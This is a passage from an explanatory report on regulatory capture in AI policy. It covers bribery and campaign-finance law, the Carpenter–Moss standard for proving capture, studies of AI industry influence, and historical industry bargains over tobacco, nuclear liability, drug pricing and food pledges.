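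Timing matters more for state and local officials. A mayor in Indiana accepted $13,000 from a truck company after his city had bought five trash trucks from it. In his case, Snyder v. United States (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the federal statute covering state and local officials applies to a reward given after an official act only if the two sides had agreed on the exchange beforehand. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Federal Bribery Law Applies Only To Quid Pro* (2024) quotes the Court's examples of such rewards, which include gift cards, lunches and framed photos. States can still ban these rewards, and a separate federal provision forbids them for federal officials.

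Snyder has already changed the outcome of the Illinois case against Anne Pramaggiore, ComEd's former chief executive. A jury convicted her in 2023, before the ruling. The trial judge later dismissed her bribery convictions but kept those for conspiracy and falsifying records. In April 2026 an appeals court ordered her release pending a new trial, according to Sidley (2026), the law firm that represents her. NPR Illinois (2026) reports that, in the court's view, nobody could tell how far the invalid bribery charges had influenced the jury's verdict on conspiracy. The instructions to Madigan's jury, by contrast, required an exchange of "this for that".

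A president is harder to prosecute than a governor. In Trump v. United States (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity for acts within their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Company executives have no such immunity, but a president can pardon them for federal crimes.

### Campaign money

Prosecutors must prove more when the payment is a campaign donation. Politicians have to raise money, and donors give to candidates whose policies they like, so an ordinary bribery test could make criminals of nearly everyone involved. The New Republic's *Will the Supreme Court Make Bribery Even Easier?* explains that the Supreme Court decided in 1991 that prosecutors must prove an "explicit" exchange. Many lower courts accept that an exchange can be explicit even if neither side states it outright, but it is unclear exactly what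 counts as explicit.

The Supreme Court had a chance in 2026 to clarify the requirement of an explicit exchange, but did not. A jury had convicted P.G. Sittenfeld, a former Cincinnati councilman, of bribery and attempted extortion after he took $20,000 from undercover agents. He appealed, arguing that prosecutors had not proved an explicit exchange. President Trump pardoned him, and Bloomberg Law's *Pardoned Ex-Cincinnati Councilman Gets Supreme Court Break* (2026) reports that in April the justices set aside the judgment and sent the case back in light of the government's request to drop the charges.

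Householder's case shows that the protection has limits. FirstEnergy's lobbyists slid a $400,000 cheque across the table while discussing the bailout with him, and one of them testified that they wanted to tie their support to the legislation. Householder argued that the First Amendment protected him because he was only keeping a campaign promise. According to Canary Media, the Justice Department replied that the amendment does not protect an exchange of money for political favours. In April 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal. AP (2026) reports that he will resume seeking a presidential pardon.

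Donors who avoid this kind of exchange have more freedom than before. In June 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court struck down limits on how much a political party may spend in coordination with its candidates, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*. They repeated that Congress may restrict campaign money only to prevent the exchange of money for official acts, or the appearance of it. In a dissent quoted by Ballotpedia, Justice Elena Kagan warned that a donor could now give a party as much as half a million dollars to pay a candidate's bills, compared with $7,000 given directly. Donors could already spend unlimited amounts if they did not coordinate with a candidate, and super PACs depend on that freedom.

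### The exchanges that remain

The safest legal route for a bargain is an act of Congress, because no individual official has to receive anything. The earlier hypothetical trade of a revenue tax for a single national standard is an example. A statute would also be hard to repeal, which would solve much of the companies' commitment problem. Its main weakness is that opponents can learn of it before it passes.

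Public pledges, like the one that persuaded the hypothetical senator to withdraw her testing bill, are legal too. If the developers break their promise, she can reintroduce the bill, but it may be less likely to pass.

The law also leaves room for bargains that nobody proposes. Suppose a super PAC funded by AI companies spends $50 million helping candidates who oppose safety rules and attacking those who support them. It makes no agreement with any candidate. A senator who notices the pattern may drop her AI testing bill to avoid becoming the next target. The companies have given something of value to their allies and received a concession from her, and it would be very difficult to prosecute anyone. This is less certain than a contract, since the companies cannot tell in advance who will give in. But they can repeat the spending at every election, and each campaign reminds legislators that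 they could be targeted if they oppose the companies.

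## How can capture be shown, and what have studies of AI policy found?

A senator who drops a testing bill because she fears the AI companies' campaign money is unlikely to say so. Researchers have to infer from indirect evidence whether the companies changed her mind, and scholars of regulation have often done this carelessly. For example, Carpenter and Moss point out that writers have repeatedly quoted an 1892 letter as evidence of capture, though it shows only that one observer with a stake in the matter expected capture. In the letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which oversaw the railroads. Olney thought the commission could satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising in little more than name, and that it would come to share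 the railroads' outlook as it aged.

Statistics on who gains from a law can mislead too. Stigler told researchers to infer a law's purpose from its effects, by looking at who gained and who lost. The economist Roger Noll objected that any regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some.

### What a claim of capture has to prove

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his co-author David Moss propose a stricter standard. Someone who alleges capture should state what the public interest required, precisely enough that a critic could disprove it. They should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing a motive is not enough, since companies have a motive to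 weaken almost any rule that costs them money.

The public interest is hard to define. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the laws that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. Capture then means that an industry has pushed policy away from the purpose of those laws. This standard could work for the European Union's AI Act, whose stated aims include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. It is less useful in the United States, where Congress has passed no comparable law for frontier AI. It also fails if the industry got what it wanted written into the law itself, as Stigler believed the railroads had done with truck limits.

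Experts don't agree on what the public interest is either. When Wei and colleagues asked AI policy specialists what regulation should achieve, the specialists named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty were also among the goals. An exemption for small developers might help innovation but reduce safety to some extent, so whether it departs from the public interest depends on which goal comes first.

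### A checklist for an invented case

Suppose an agency proposes a rule requiring outside testing of every AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Five developers object. The final rule raises the threshold tenfold, which exempts two of them. Four checks would help establish whether the companies' pressure caused the change.

Timing is the easiest part to show. The companies must have acted before the officials decided, or the officials must have expected them to act. But companies comment on nearly every rule that affects them, so this order of events proves little. Rewards that officials receive later are just as ambiguous. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and left just over a year later for a senior job at a regulated company. They consider capture plausible in this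 case, but not proved.

Documents can reveal why officials acted, especially drafts, internal emails and notes in which the officials give their own reasons. A lobbyist's boast to a client is weaker evidence, because lobbyists want their clients to think they are effective. Prosecutors in the Illinois electricity case had secret recordings and a cooperating executive, but academics usually have to rely on published records and whatever people choose to disclose.

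Researchers also have to estimate what would have happened without the pressure. Comparing the draft with the final rule is a start, but officials sometimes propose more than they expect to get, or soften a draft in advance to avoid a fight. Comparing states that considered similar bills can also mislead. If companies lobby hardest where a strict law is most likely to pass, those states may still end up with stricter laws than the rest, and lobbying would look ineffective even if it had weakened every bill.

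Carpenter and Moss (2014) warn in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that a match between a decision and an industry's wishes may reflect ordinary representation, a reasonable concern for some feature of the industry, or an overlap between the industry's interests and the public's, rather than capture. In the invented case, the agency may have learned that models below the new threshold were harmless. If so, its files should contain the evidence, and independent experts should find it convincing. University laboratories may also have asked for the higher threshold, or the White House may have ordered it out of fear of falling behind China.

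The results below illustrate how differently these kinds of evidence should count. They assume an investigator who starts with a 30 percent estimate that company pressure caused the change, then updates it using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. All the inputs are invented.

| What the investigator finds | Chance of finding it if pressure caused the change | Chance of finding it otherwise | Revised estimate |
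|---|---|---|---|
| Companies met officials beforehand | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| The final rule copies a company's wording | 40% | 10% | 63% |
| A memo in which officials admit giving way against their own judgement | 20% | 1% | 90% |
| No such memo | 80% | 99% | 26% |

Meetings between officials and AI companies are weak evidence of capture because they would probably have taken place without it. Failing to find a memo that documents capture is only weak evidence against it, since officials seldom write such things down.

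The prior probability of capture also matters, and there are reasons to set it fairly high for AI. Dickinson argues that the best-organised groups tend to capture lawmaking on fast-moving technology, and that regulators cannot gather all the information they need to write good rules for it. These are reasons to expect capture, not evidence that it has happened. The lack of information also makes an innocent explanation more likely, since an agency that cannot keep up with the technology may write a weak rule without pressure from anyone.

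### Is the standard too strict?

Few cases meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. They think the best American candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market. In 1975 a Justice Department official told a Senate subcommittee that regulators generally used their discretion in favour of the companies they oversaw, and the government later abolished the board. Carpenter and Moss still consider industry's role hard to prove. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls their definition "exceptionally demanding" and infers that perhaps no case meets it without controversy.

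Carpenter and Moss accept that their high standard of proof may miss some real capture. They defend it because they think false diagnoses are far more common than missed ones, and because people who see capture everywhere tend to recommend abolishing the regulation. The second reason has less force when the concern is that companies have weakened a rule, since the natural remedy is then a stronger rule. They also concede that citizens and policymakers nearly always have to decide on inconclusive evidence. A legislature that saw a 30 percent chance that AI companies had bought a law could reasonably restrict gifts from them, but it would be wrong to state the suspicion as fact.

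There is also no agreed unit for measuring capture. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* asks whether one slightly weakened rule or one missed inspection is enough to call a regulator captured. This matters less for a light-touch bargain, because the claim concerns a particular exchange. It is usually better to ask whether companies obtained a specific concession than whether they have captured "AI policy".

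### What policy experts report

Wei and colleagues chose interviews because most information about industry influence is not public. In January and February 2024, the lead author interviewed experts online for 40 to 60 minutes each. The 17 interviews were with one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and people at American, British and European think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The team found them through their employers, lists of AI policy experts, web searches and referrals. It did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

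Each interviewee saw a list of ways companies might influence policy, could add to it, and said which ones were most relevant to AI. Two researchers then coded the transcripts independently, and the other two settled disagreements. The final list has fifteen mechanisms in five groups.

| Group | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings; procedural obstruction |
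| Incentives | Donations, gifts and bribes; private threats; the revolving door |
| Information | Agenda-setting; information management, such as withholding or selecting facts; information overload |
| Culture | Shared group identity; personal relationships; the status of industry figures |
| Indirect influence | Influence over academics, private regulators such as auditors, the media, or public opinion |

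Agenda-setting was identified as important in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in 9. The published abstract by Wei and colleagues also lists status and media capture, with 7 each. The team did not draw a random sample, so these counts do not show what share of all experts agree. The team defends the sample size on the grounds that few people work in the field and that interview studies of similar size have often reached the point where further interviews add little.

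Interviewees said companies set the agenda by warning of an AI arms race with China, steering officials towards some risks and away from others, and choosing the measures by which people judge a model safe. One said companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they know more than anyone else. Others thought voluntary safety policies set the terms for later regulation. Wei and colleagues say such agenda-setting is not always harmful, since self-regulation can often be beneficial.

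This kind of evidence can suggest that a company gained access without showing that it got weaker rules. For example, an interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. When Schumer held his first forum on AI, Microsoft was the only company with two representatives there. The timing fits the idea that the hire helped Microsoft gain access, but the company might have been given a second seat anyway because of its size.

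Expertise is equally hard to classify. Some companies help pay for technical staff in government, and one interviewee said that having more such staff in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme regulation less likely. That could be because the staff bring the industry's views with them, or because they can recognise a badly drafted bill.

Most interviewees did not believe that American policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, although many worried about how much influence the industry had. Wei and colleagues also warn against concluding that capture has happened while the debate over regulation continues. In early 2024 there was little to capture, since no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules written for general-purpose AI.

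The interviews give only limited support to the idea that companies bargain for lighter rules. Four experts considered donations and gifts important, a fifth expected them to become so, and nobody reported private threats. The experts most often mentioned channels that involve ideas and information rather than payment. However, outsiders cannot easily see a private exchange, and the industry's political spending has grown since the interviews. The number of experts who cited each mechanism is therefore a less reliable guide today than the list of mechanisms.

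### What news reports contain

The AIAL study instead used news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Its researchers drew up a list of 27 mechanisms from earlier literature and media reports, tested it on 25 articles, and then applied it to 75 more, all from Reuters, to see how often each mechanism appeared. Annotators coded the articles by hand, using a standard template that also recorded the arguments companies and officials gave.

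The AIAL team found 249 instances of capture, or about two and a half per article. One of the two most common categories was efforts to shape debate and knowledge. The other was "elusion of law", which covers violations and disputed interpretations of competition, privacy, copyright and labour law. The team found that people most often justified capture by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, or that the national interest requires a lighter touch.

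Many of these instances would fail Carpenter and Moss's test, which applies to ideas as well as money. An executive who complains about red tape may be trying to change policy, but the article that quotes her will rarely show whether policymakers listened. A company that breaks privacy law has not captured the regulator unless it has also influenced how the regulator responds.

The choice of articles also affects the counts. Reporters covering a summit hear many speeches about innovation but see few private negotiations, so their articles will mention public arguments more often than quiet favours, whichever matters more. The study is therefore better evidence of which arguments circulate when governments discuss AI than of how companies get the policies they want.

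The researchers acknowledge much of this, describing their work as mainly descriptive and interpretive and saying that it does not try to quantify how much capture occurs. A comment on the findings in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* says the team "cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence, but that the attempts seem to hint at such a loss. Yet the paper's abstract urges policymakers and the public to treat the extent and breadth of capture as an emergency. That conclusion needs evidence from outside the coded articles, because a count of reported attempts cannot show how many succeeded.

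### What companies tell regulators in writing

In a November 2026 study, Tran and colleagues collected public comments, which are closer to rulemaking because agencies must consider them before issuing a final regulation. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. The team extracted the citations with a language model, which found 81 to 90 percent of those that people had marked by hand in a test sample.

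Individual businesses do not seem to overwhelm agencies with studies, but the results are less reassuring about the industry as a whole. Trade associations, which typically represent companies, formed a separate category and cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so companies may be leaving legal arguments to them. A comment can also influence an agency without citing anything, for example by supplying a developer's own test results.

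Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters in how much they cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do so more, as earlier research on the food industry had found. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. These were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. The team concludes that the risk of capture through information lies with a small set of organisations rather than with industry as a whole. However, 64 percent of businesses' self-citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

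The sample may leave out some of the most interesting cases, because it includes only proposals and requests that led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. If companies had persuaded an agency to drop a proposal and the agency had published nothing, the sample would not include that case.

Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what effect the citations had on regulators, and that many of the proposals have not led to a regulation that could be used to test for influence. They add that companies have large advantages in other areas, including lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

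### Connecting influence to a rule

A better test would compare public comments with the final rules, as research on other subjects has done. Tran and colleagues describe work of this kind by Susan Webb Yackee and others, which found that agencies do respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence. But computer analyses of large numbers of comments have found at best weak links between what people requested and what the final rules contained. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they did so to build a record that would stand up in court. An agency's citation of a company's comment is therefore poor evidence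 that the company got what it wanted.

For AI, the most promising material is a bill or code that went through several public drafts. A researcher can find a clause that became weaker, identify who asked for the change and when, and check whether officials had other reasons to make it. Interviews and leaked emails can show what happened between drafts.

This approach works less well when a government never writes a rule, because there are no drafts to compare. The researcher then has to estimate what the government would have done without the industry's influence, perhaps from abandoned proposals or from the behaviour of similar governments. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, and a lack of regulation is harder to trace to the companies than weak regulation is.

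## What happened when other industries bargained for lighter rules?

Researchers who study AI policy rarely see both sides of a bargain, but some older industries have left fuller records. Cigarette makers made American states a written offer in 1997. Nuclear companies told Congress in 1956 and 1957 what they wanted before they would build reactors. Congressional investigators published drug makers' emails about a 2009 deal with the White House. Food and alcohol companies in England signed public pledges from 2011.

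### Cigarettes and the right to sue

In the mid-1990s, American states began suing the big tobacco companies to recover what they spent treating smokers through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. After 40 states sued, the companies proposed a settlement in June 1997. They would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for the first time. In return, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco, Opioids, and Global Settlements* (2019), all pending suits by states, local governments and groups of smokers would end, and nobody could bring such suits again. Individual smokers could still sue, but a yearly cap would limit what the companies had to pay them.

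The proposal would have made the rules on selling cigarettes stricter and, in return, limited lawsuits against the companies. Its preamble, in the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Text* (1997), promised a "total reformation and restructuring" of the business. A senator from Nebraska argued in the Congressional Record (1998) that the companies had made the offer because they feared juries, not Congress.

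But the two sides needed Congress, because only a federal law could give the FDA authority over tobacco or override smokers' rights under state law. The Christian Science Monitor's *Back to Court Cases on Tobacco* reported that both sides underestimated how much legislators would change the terms, and that opponents of the industry took the offer as a sign of weakness. A U.S. Senate committee report describes the resulting bill, which raised the payments to $516 billion and roughly doubled the penalties for missing targets on youth smoking. The bill kept a yearly cap on damages but settled only the government suits and one class action, leaving everyone else free to sue. The companies withdrew their support and advertised against the bill, which failed in the summer of 1998.

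The companies then went back to the states. In November 1998, four of them signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, promising about $206 billion over 25 years. The other four states had already settled separately for about $40 billion. The companies also accepted limits on advertising and disbanded two trade associations. They did not get the protection from class actions and punitive damages they had wanted, nor did the states get FDA regulation, which Congress authorised only in 2009.

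The payments under the state tobacco settlements work like a tax. Viscusi and Hersch (2010), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, put their total cost at about 40 cents a pack and expected smokers to bear most of it. Negotiators agreed the terms in secret, and no state legislature ratified them. States that wanted their full share also had to charge new cigarette makers the same amount per pack, even though those companies had caused none of the past harm. Stigler would have recognised this as a barrier to entry, but it did little for the market leader, Philip Morris, which had 49 percent of the market in both 1998 and 2005.

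The companies also overestimated how much the settlement would protect them from lawsuits. Tobacco shares had risen on signs of a settlement because investors expected it to end the threat from litigation. Before 1998 the industry had never paid damages to an individual smoker. Afterwards juries began to award enormous sums, several in the billions, although higher courts overturned some of the largest. Viscusi and Hersch suggest that such a big settlement made the companies look guilty and got jurors used to thinking in billions. The settlement with Minnesota had also put the companies' internal documents online, which made later cases cheaper to bring.

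The payments gave states a financial reason to help Philip Morris appeal one of those verdicts. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered the company to pay smokers more than $10 billion and to post a $12 billion bond if it wanted to appeal. Philip Morris warned that it might then miss its next payment to the states, which was worth $2.6 billion. Washington State's attorney general, Christine Gregoire, who had led the negotiation of the 1998 settlement, and 36 other attorneys general asked the judge for a bond low enough to protect the payments, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. They said they were acting for "innocent third parties", meaning the states and their citizens, rather than for Philip Morris. They also threatened to sue the company if it failed to pay. Several of the largest states, including California and New York, did not join them, according to California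 Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*. The judge reduced the bond.

Some states had a further reason to worry because they had sold bonds backed by future tobacco payments to get the money at once. Credit-rating firms had downgraded $18 billion of these bonds after the verdict, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Slashes Philip Morris’ Appeal Bond*.

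It is less clear that the states protected cigarette sales. They had a much stronger interest in keeping the companies solvent. Payments do fall when national sales fall, and by 2025 the states in the main settlement, together with a few territories, had received $171.2 billion, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, compared with an original estimate of $204.5 billion. But a state that discourages smoking loses only its own share of the resulting drop in payments. California has the largest share, at about 13 percent, so it would lose about $13 million for every $100 million that its policies took off the national payment. It could easily recover that through a higher cigarette tax. Between 1998 and 2008, all but five states raised their cigarette taxes, twenty of them by a dollar a pack or more.

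The states did neglect prevention. From 2000 to 2005, only 3.5 percent of the money went to tobacco control, while 23 percent went to filling budget gaps. The settlement did not require states to spend the money differently, as *Tobacco Settlement*, a 2001 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, pointed out. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* (Jayawardhana, Bradford and colleagues, 2014) compared states over four years between 1999 and 2006 and found weaker anti-smoking efforts where payments were higher. Each extra dollar per resident was associated with a drop of 0.316 on an index that runs from about −2 to +4. That relationship cannot hold over the whole range of payments, because an extra $10 would then move a state across half the index. The direction is believable, but the study cannot show that the money caused the weaker efforts.

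### A cap on the cost of nuclear accidents

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build and run nuclear power plants, but the profits were uncertain and a serious accident could have ruined the owner. At hearings in 1956 and 1957, utilities and equipment makers categorically refused to take part unless Congress limited their liability, as Chief Justice Warren Burger recounted in the Supreme Court's 1978 Duke Power decision. In return for the limit, the companies promised to build an industry the government wanted, rather than offering money, and they stated this condition openly in their testimony.

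Congress granted the nuclear industry a limit on its liability for accidents in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. For decades, victims of one accident could recover at most $560 million under the Act, partly from private insurance and partly from the government. Congress meant the arrangement to last ten years but has extended it five times, most recently in 2024. The government can now offer the protection to new reactors until the end of 2065.

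The cap has risen greatly, and the industry now pays for nearly all of the cover. Each site must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every large reactor in the country owe up to $158 million per reactor towards the rest, whoever was at fault. With 95 reactors, this brings the total available to $15.5 billion before a possible surcharge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Owners must also give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Beyond the cap, Congress would decide whether to pay and where to find the money.

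People who lived near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas challenged the law in 1973. A trial judge agreed that the cap was unconstitutional because it encouraged carelessness and gave victims nothing in return for losing the right to full damages. The Supreme Court reversed him. Chief Justice Burger thought that victims did get an assured fund and a commitment by Congress to take further action after a disaster. He also pointed out that the cap did not weaken the strict licensing of reactors, and that an accident could bankrupt the plant's owner anyway. He admitted that any cap would be arbitrary.

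Economists have mostly argued about whether the cap is a subsidy. Benjamin Zycher argued in a letter published in 1992 that it was not, because no accident had ever led to payouts above the cap. The largest set of claims, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, came to about $71 million. Anthony Heyes, an economist then at the University of London, answered Zycher in a 2002 article for the Cato Institute. He argued that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed.

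Heyes is right about that, but nobody knows how large the subsidy is. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, tried to infer it from what insurers charged to cover the first $160 million of damage and the official estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident. They fitted a curve through the losses in between and arrived at $60 million per reactor per year for the period before 1982. Heyes and a co-author later corrected what they saw as an error in the method, which cut its estimates by a factor of about ten. He then disowned both results, because the method assumes that insurers know the true risk. He guessed that the subsidy was between half a cent and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

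The cap's effect on safety is just as hard to measure. Suppose an accident causes $100 billion of damage to the public. The reactor's owner, if it has only one, would owe $158 million beyond its insurance, or less than 0.2 percent of the damage. Losing the plant too is a strong incentive to be careful, but the owner's losses would still be far smaller than the damage. But the owners of the other 94 reactors would owe the same amount per reactor, which gives the industry a reason to watch its weakest members.

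Supporters of the cap reply that there would have been no American nuclear industry without it, and the Congressional Research Service also considers the limits crucial in the 1950s. But this does not show whether the bargain was a good one. If companies would not build reactors while facing the full cost of accidents, the public needed some other reason to want the reactors, such as cheaper power or an advantage that private investors could not capture. Heyes thought the case for protecting an infant industry was coherent in the 1950s but hard to make by 2002. Reactors under 100 megawatts still have the old terms, with total liability limited to $560 million and the government paying whatever part of that the required insurance does not cover.

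### The drug makers and health reform

In 2009, the Obama administration wanted to pass a health reform law and avoid opposition from the drug industry. The industry's trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), had spent tens of millions of dollars on advertisements against President Clinton's plan in 1993 and 1994, according to a book by John McDonough quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

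PhRMA agreed to about $80 billion in savings over ten years, mostly through larger rebates to Medicaid and a new fee. The White House had asked for $100 billion, according to a memo by House Republicans that BenefitsPro (2012) obtained. PhRMA also committed $150 million to advertising supporting the law. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that nearly $70 million of this passed through two political groups that White House officials had helped organise.

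In exchange, the White House agreed to resist several measures that the industry opposed. One would have let patients import cheaper drugs, and industry emails confirmed that officials had agreed to "kill" it, according to AJMC's *W.H. Pushed Hard for PhRMA Health Reform Deal*. The companies also avoided a new requirement to pay rebates on drugs for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. The import ban kept prices up, so keeping it was closer to the protection Stigler described than to a lighter rule.

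The public knew the outline of this deal at the time but not the details. Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee released emails between the participants in May and June 2012, five months before a presidential election. The emails are strong evidence of linkage. The trade magazine MM&M thought the scandal was overblown but accepted that PhRMA had agreed to fund the advertisements as part of the deal. However, the investigators chose which documents to publish, and the White House called the release "nakedly political".

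The two parties disagreed more about who had pressured whom than about the exchange itself. The Office of Rep. Cliff Stearns (2012), the Republican who led the investigation, accused the White House of using threats to win the industry's support, which would make the deal rent extraction. But GaBI Online's *Squabbles continue over Obama health bill* (2012) quotes a drug lobbyist's May 2009 email to colleagues, sent after bad publicity about the plan's cost, which called it "perfect timing to cut our deal". Both descriptions are probably partly true, because the industry and the bill could each damage the other, which gave both sides something to threaten and something to offer.

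The law passed in March 2010, and the import ban survived. In a memo quoted by The Washington Times (2012), senior Democrats on the committee replied to the Republicans that the final law had changed the $80 billion deal, and that its drug provisions had already saved older patients more than $3 billion. Judging the bargain requires comparing that benefit with what patients would have saved through imports and Medicare rebates, and allowing for the chance that a hostile drug industry would have defeated the whole law. The public may have done well out of the deal if it was necessary to pass the law, but the White House probably gave up too much if the law would have passed anyway.

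### Pledges on food and alcohol

In 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in England. Companies, charities and public bodies signed voluntary pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. Drinks companies and retailers pledged to label more than 80 percent of products on the shelf with alcohol units, official drinking guidelines and a pregnancy warning by December 2013.

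The companies benefited mainly because the government did not legislate. *Comparative institutional analysis for public health* quotes Andrew Lansley, the health secretary, as saying that partnership could bring "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". Lansley presented the pledges as a better route than a law, but the link between the pledges and the lighter rules is weaker here than in the other cases, because a government that disliked regulating business might have left the companies alone even without pledges.

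Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association and the Royal College of Physicians, joined the early discussions on alcohol but refused to sign. *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* reports that they objected to the industry's conflicts of interest and to the choice of weak policies that suited companies, and that they could not tell what would happen to companies that broke their pledges.

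Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine later evaluated whether the pledges had led organisations to do anything they would not have done otherwise. In *Getting England to be more physically active*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) reviewed the signatories' published plans and progress reports on exercise. The group's evaluations found that many of the pledged actions were already under way. If a supermarket was going to label its bottles anyway, its pledge to do so gave the government nothing in return for any law that ministers dropped. In *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018) tried to explain the scheme's "lack of impact" in all four areas.

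### What separated the better deals

The table compares the deals on four features that might explain how well they served the public. It lists the two tobacco deals separately because their terms were so different.

| Deal | Were the terms public? | Did a legislature vote on it? | Did payments depend on harm? | What happened to liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, 1997 | Yes | Congress rewrote it, then dropped it | Partly, through penalties for youth smoking | Most suits would have ended |
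| Tobacco, 1998 | Only after secret talks | No | On cigarette sales | Smokers could still sue |
| Nuclear power, 1957 | Yes | Yes, with five extensions | Not at first; reactor owners now share the cost of an accident | A cap applies |
| Medicines, 2009 | In outline; details came in 2012 | On the reform law, not the deal itself | No | No change |
| Food and alcohol, 2011 | Yes | No | No payments | No change |

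The 1998 tobacco settlement has the strongest claim to have served the public, because it raised cigarette prices, restricted advertising and left smokers free to sue. The Responsibility Deal has the weakest claim. Judging the other two requires guessing what would have happened without them. Four industries are too few to show which feature mattered most, but some explanations fit these cases better than others.

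Publishing the terms was not enough to make them good. The English pledges were public from the start, so the health organisations could criticise them, but this gave nobody the power to improve them. The negotiators of the 1998 settlement met in secret and still got a fairly good result, perhaps because they had lawsuits to fall back on.

A vote in Congress did more to protect people who were left out of the negotiations. The 1997 tobacco proposal would have traded away the legal claims of millions of smokers, and Congress refused to do this on the terms the companies offered. As a result, FDA regulation arrived about a decade later than it might have. Congress can also vote to prolong a concession. It approved the cap on nuclear accident liability as a temporary measure but has since extended it to 2065, by which time the cap will have been available to new reactors for 108 years.

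How a payment is calculated also matters. The penalties for youth smoking would have risen if more teenagers smoked, which would have given tobacco companies a reason to stop selling to them. The 1998 payments depend on total sales, and only loosely on harm, so a company selling a perfectly safe cigarette would owe just as much per pack. Both designs leave the government's income dependent on the industry it regulates.

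Preserving people's right to sue seems to have been the most valuable protection. When the states settled with tobacco companies in 1998, they did not know what smokers' own claims were worth. They left those claims intact, so a mistake about the price did less damage, and courts could keep hearing new evidence for years. Under Price-Anderson, if the losses from a nuclear accident exceed the fund, victims can only ask Congress for help. A disaster on the scale of Fukushima, where damages have exceeded $90 billion, would leave American victims tens of billions of dollars short.

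### Where the likeness to AI fails

Of these industries, nuclear power is the most like frontier AI, because the harm people fear most is rare and very large. AI developers might well ask for a similar cap on liability. But Congress capped nuclear liability to get that industry started, and AI developers have already built theirs with no cap, so it would be hard for them to argue that AI couldn't exist without one.

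Burger also relied on the government's licensing of every reactor. A legislature that limited AI developers' liability without requiring approval for their models would give up one safeguard without having the other. The shared fund would also be hard to copy for AI. The nuclear industry splits the bill across 95 reactors, while five AI developers paying the same $158 million each would raise only $790 million. To match the reactors' $15 billion, each developer would have to pay $3 billion, and the total would still cover only half a percent of the $3 trillion disaster in the earlier example.

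Cigarettes cause steady harm that doctors can count, and the states had Medicaid bills to show a court. The tobacco companies paid because they feared what juries would do with decades of evidence. A government cannot sue over the costs of an AI disaster that has not happened, so it would have much less to threaten developers with when bargaining over that risk. A charge on sales would also be a poor substitute for liability, since one person misusing a model could do more damage than a billion ordinary users.

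Mistakes in the drug and food deals were also easier to correct. Congress can revisit drug prices, and Parliament can require labels if companies fail to provide them. Patients and consumers were harmed in the meantime, but slowly enough for a later government to notice. If weak AI rules led to a catastrophe, the correction might come too late. AI companies' voluntary commitments are also harder to police than the English pledges were, because anyone can count the labels on bottles in a supermarket, but outsiders can't easily check whether a developer has tested a model as thoroughly as it promised.

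## What happens when overseers are paid by those they oversee?

Someone has to pay the skilled people who check whether a developer has tested a model properly. In several older industries, the money came from the companies being inspected. An overseer can depend on those companies for its budget, for revenue it has to raise for the government, or for its fee. How badly this has gone seems to depend more on whether a company could punish a strict overseer by withholding the money than on where the money came from.

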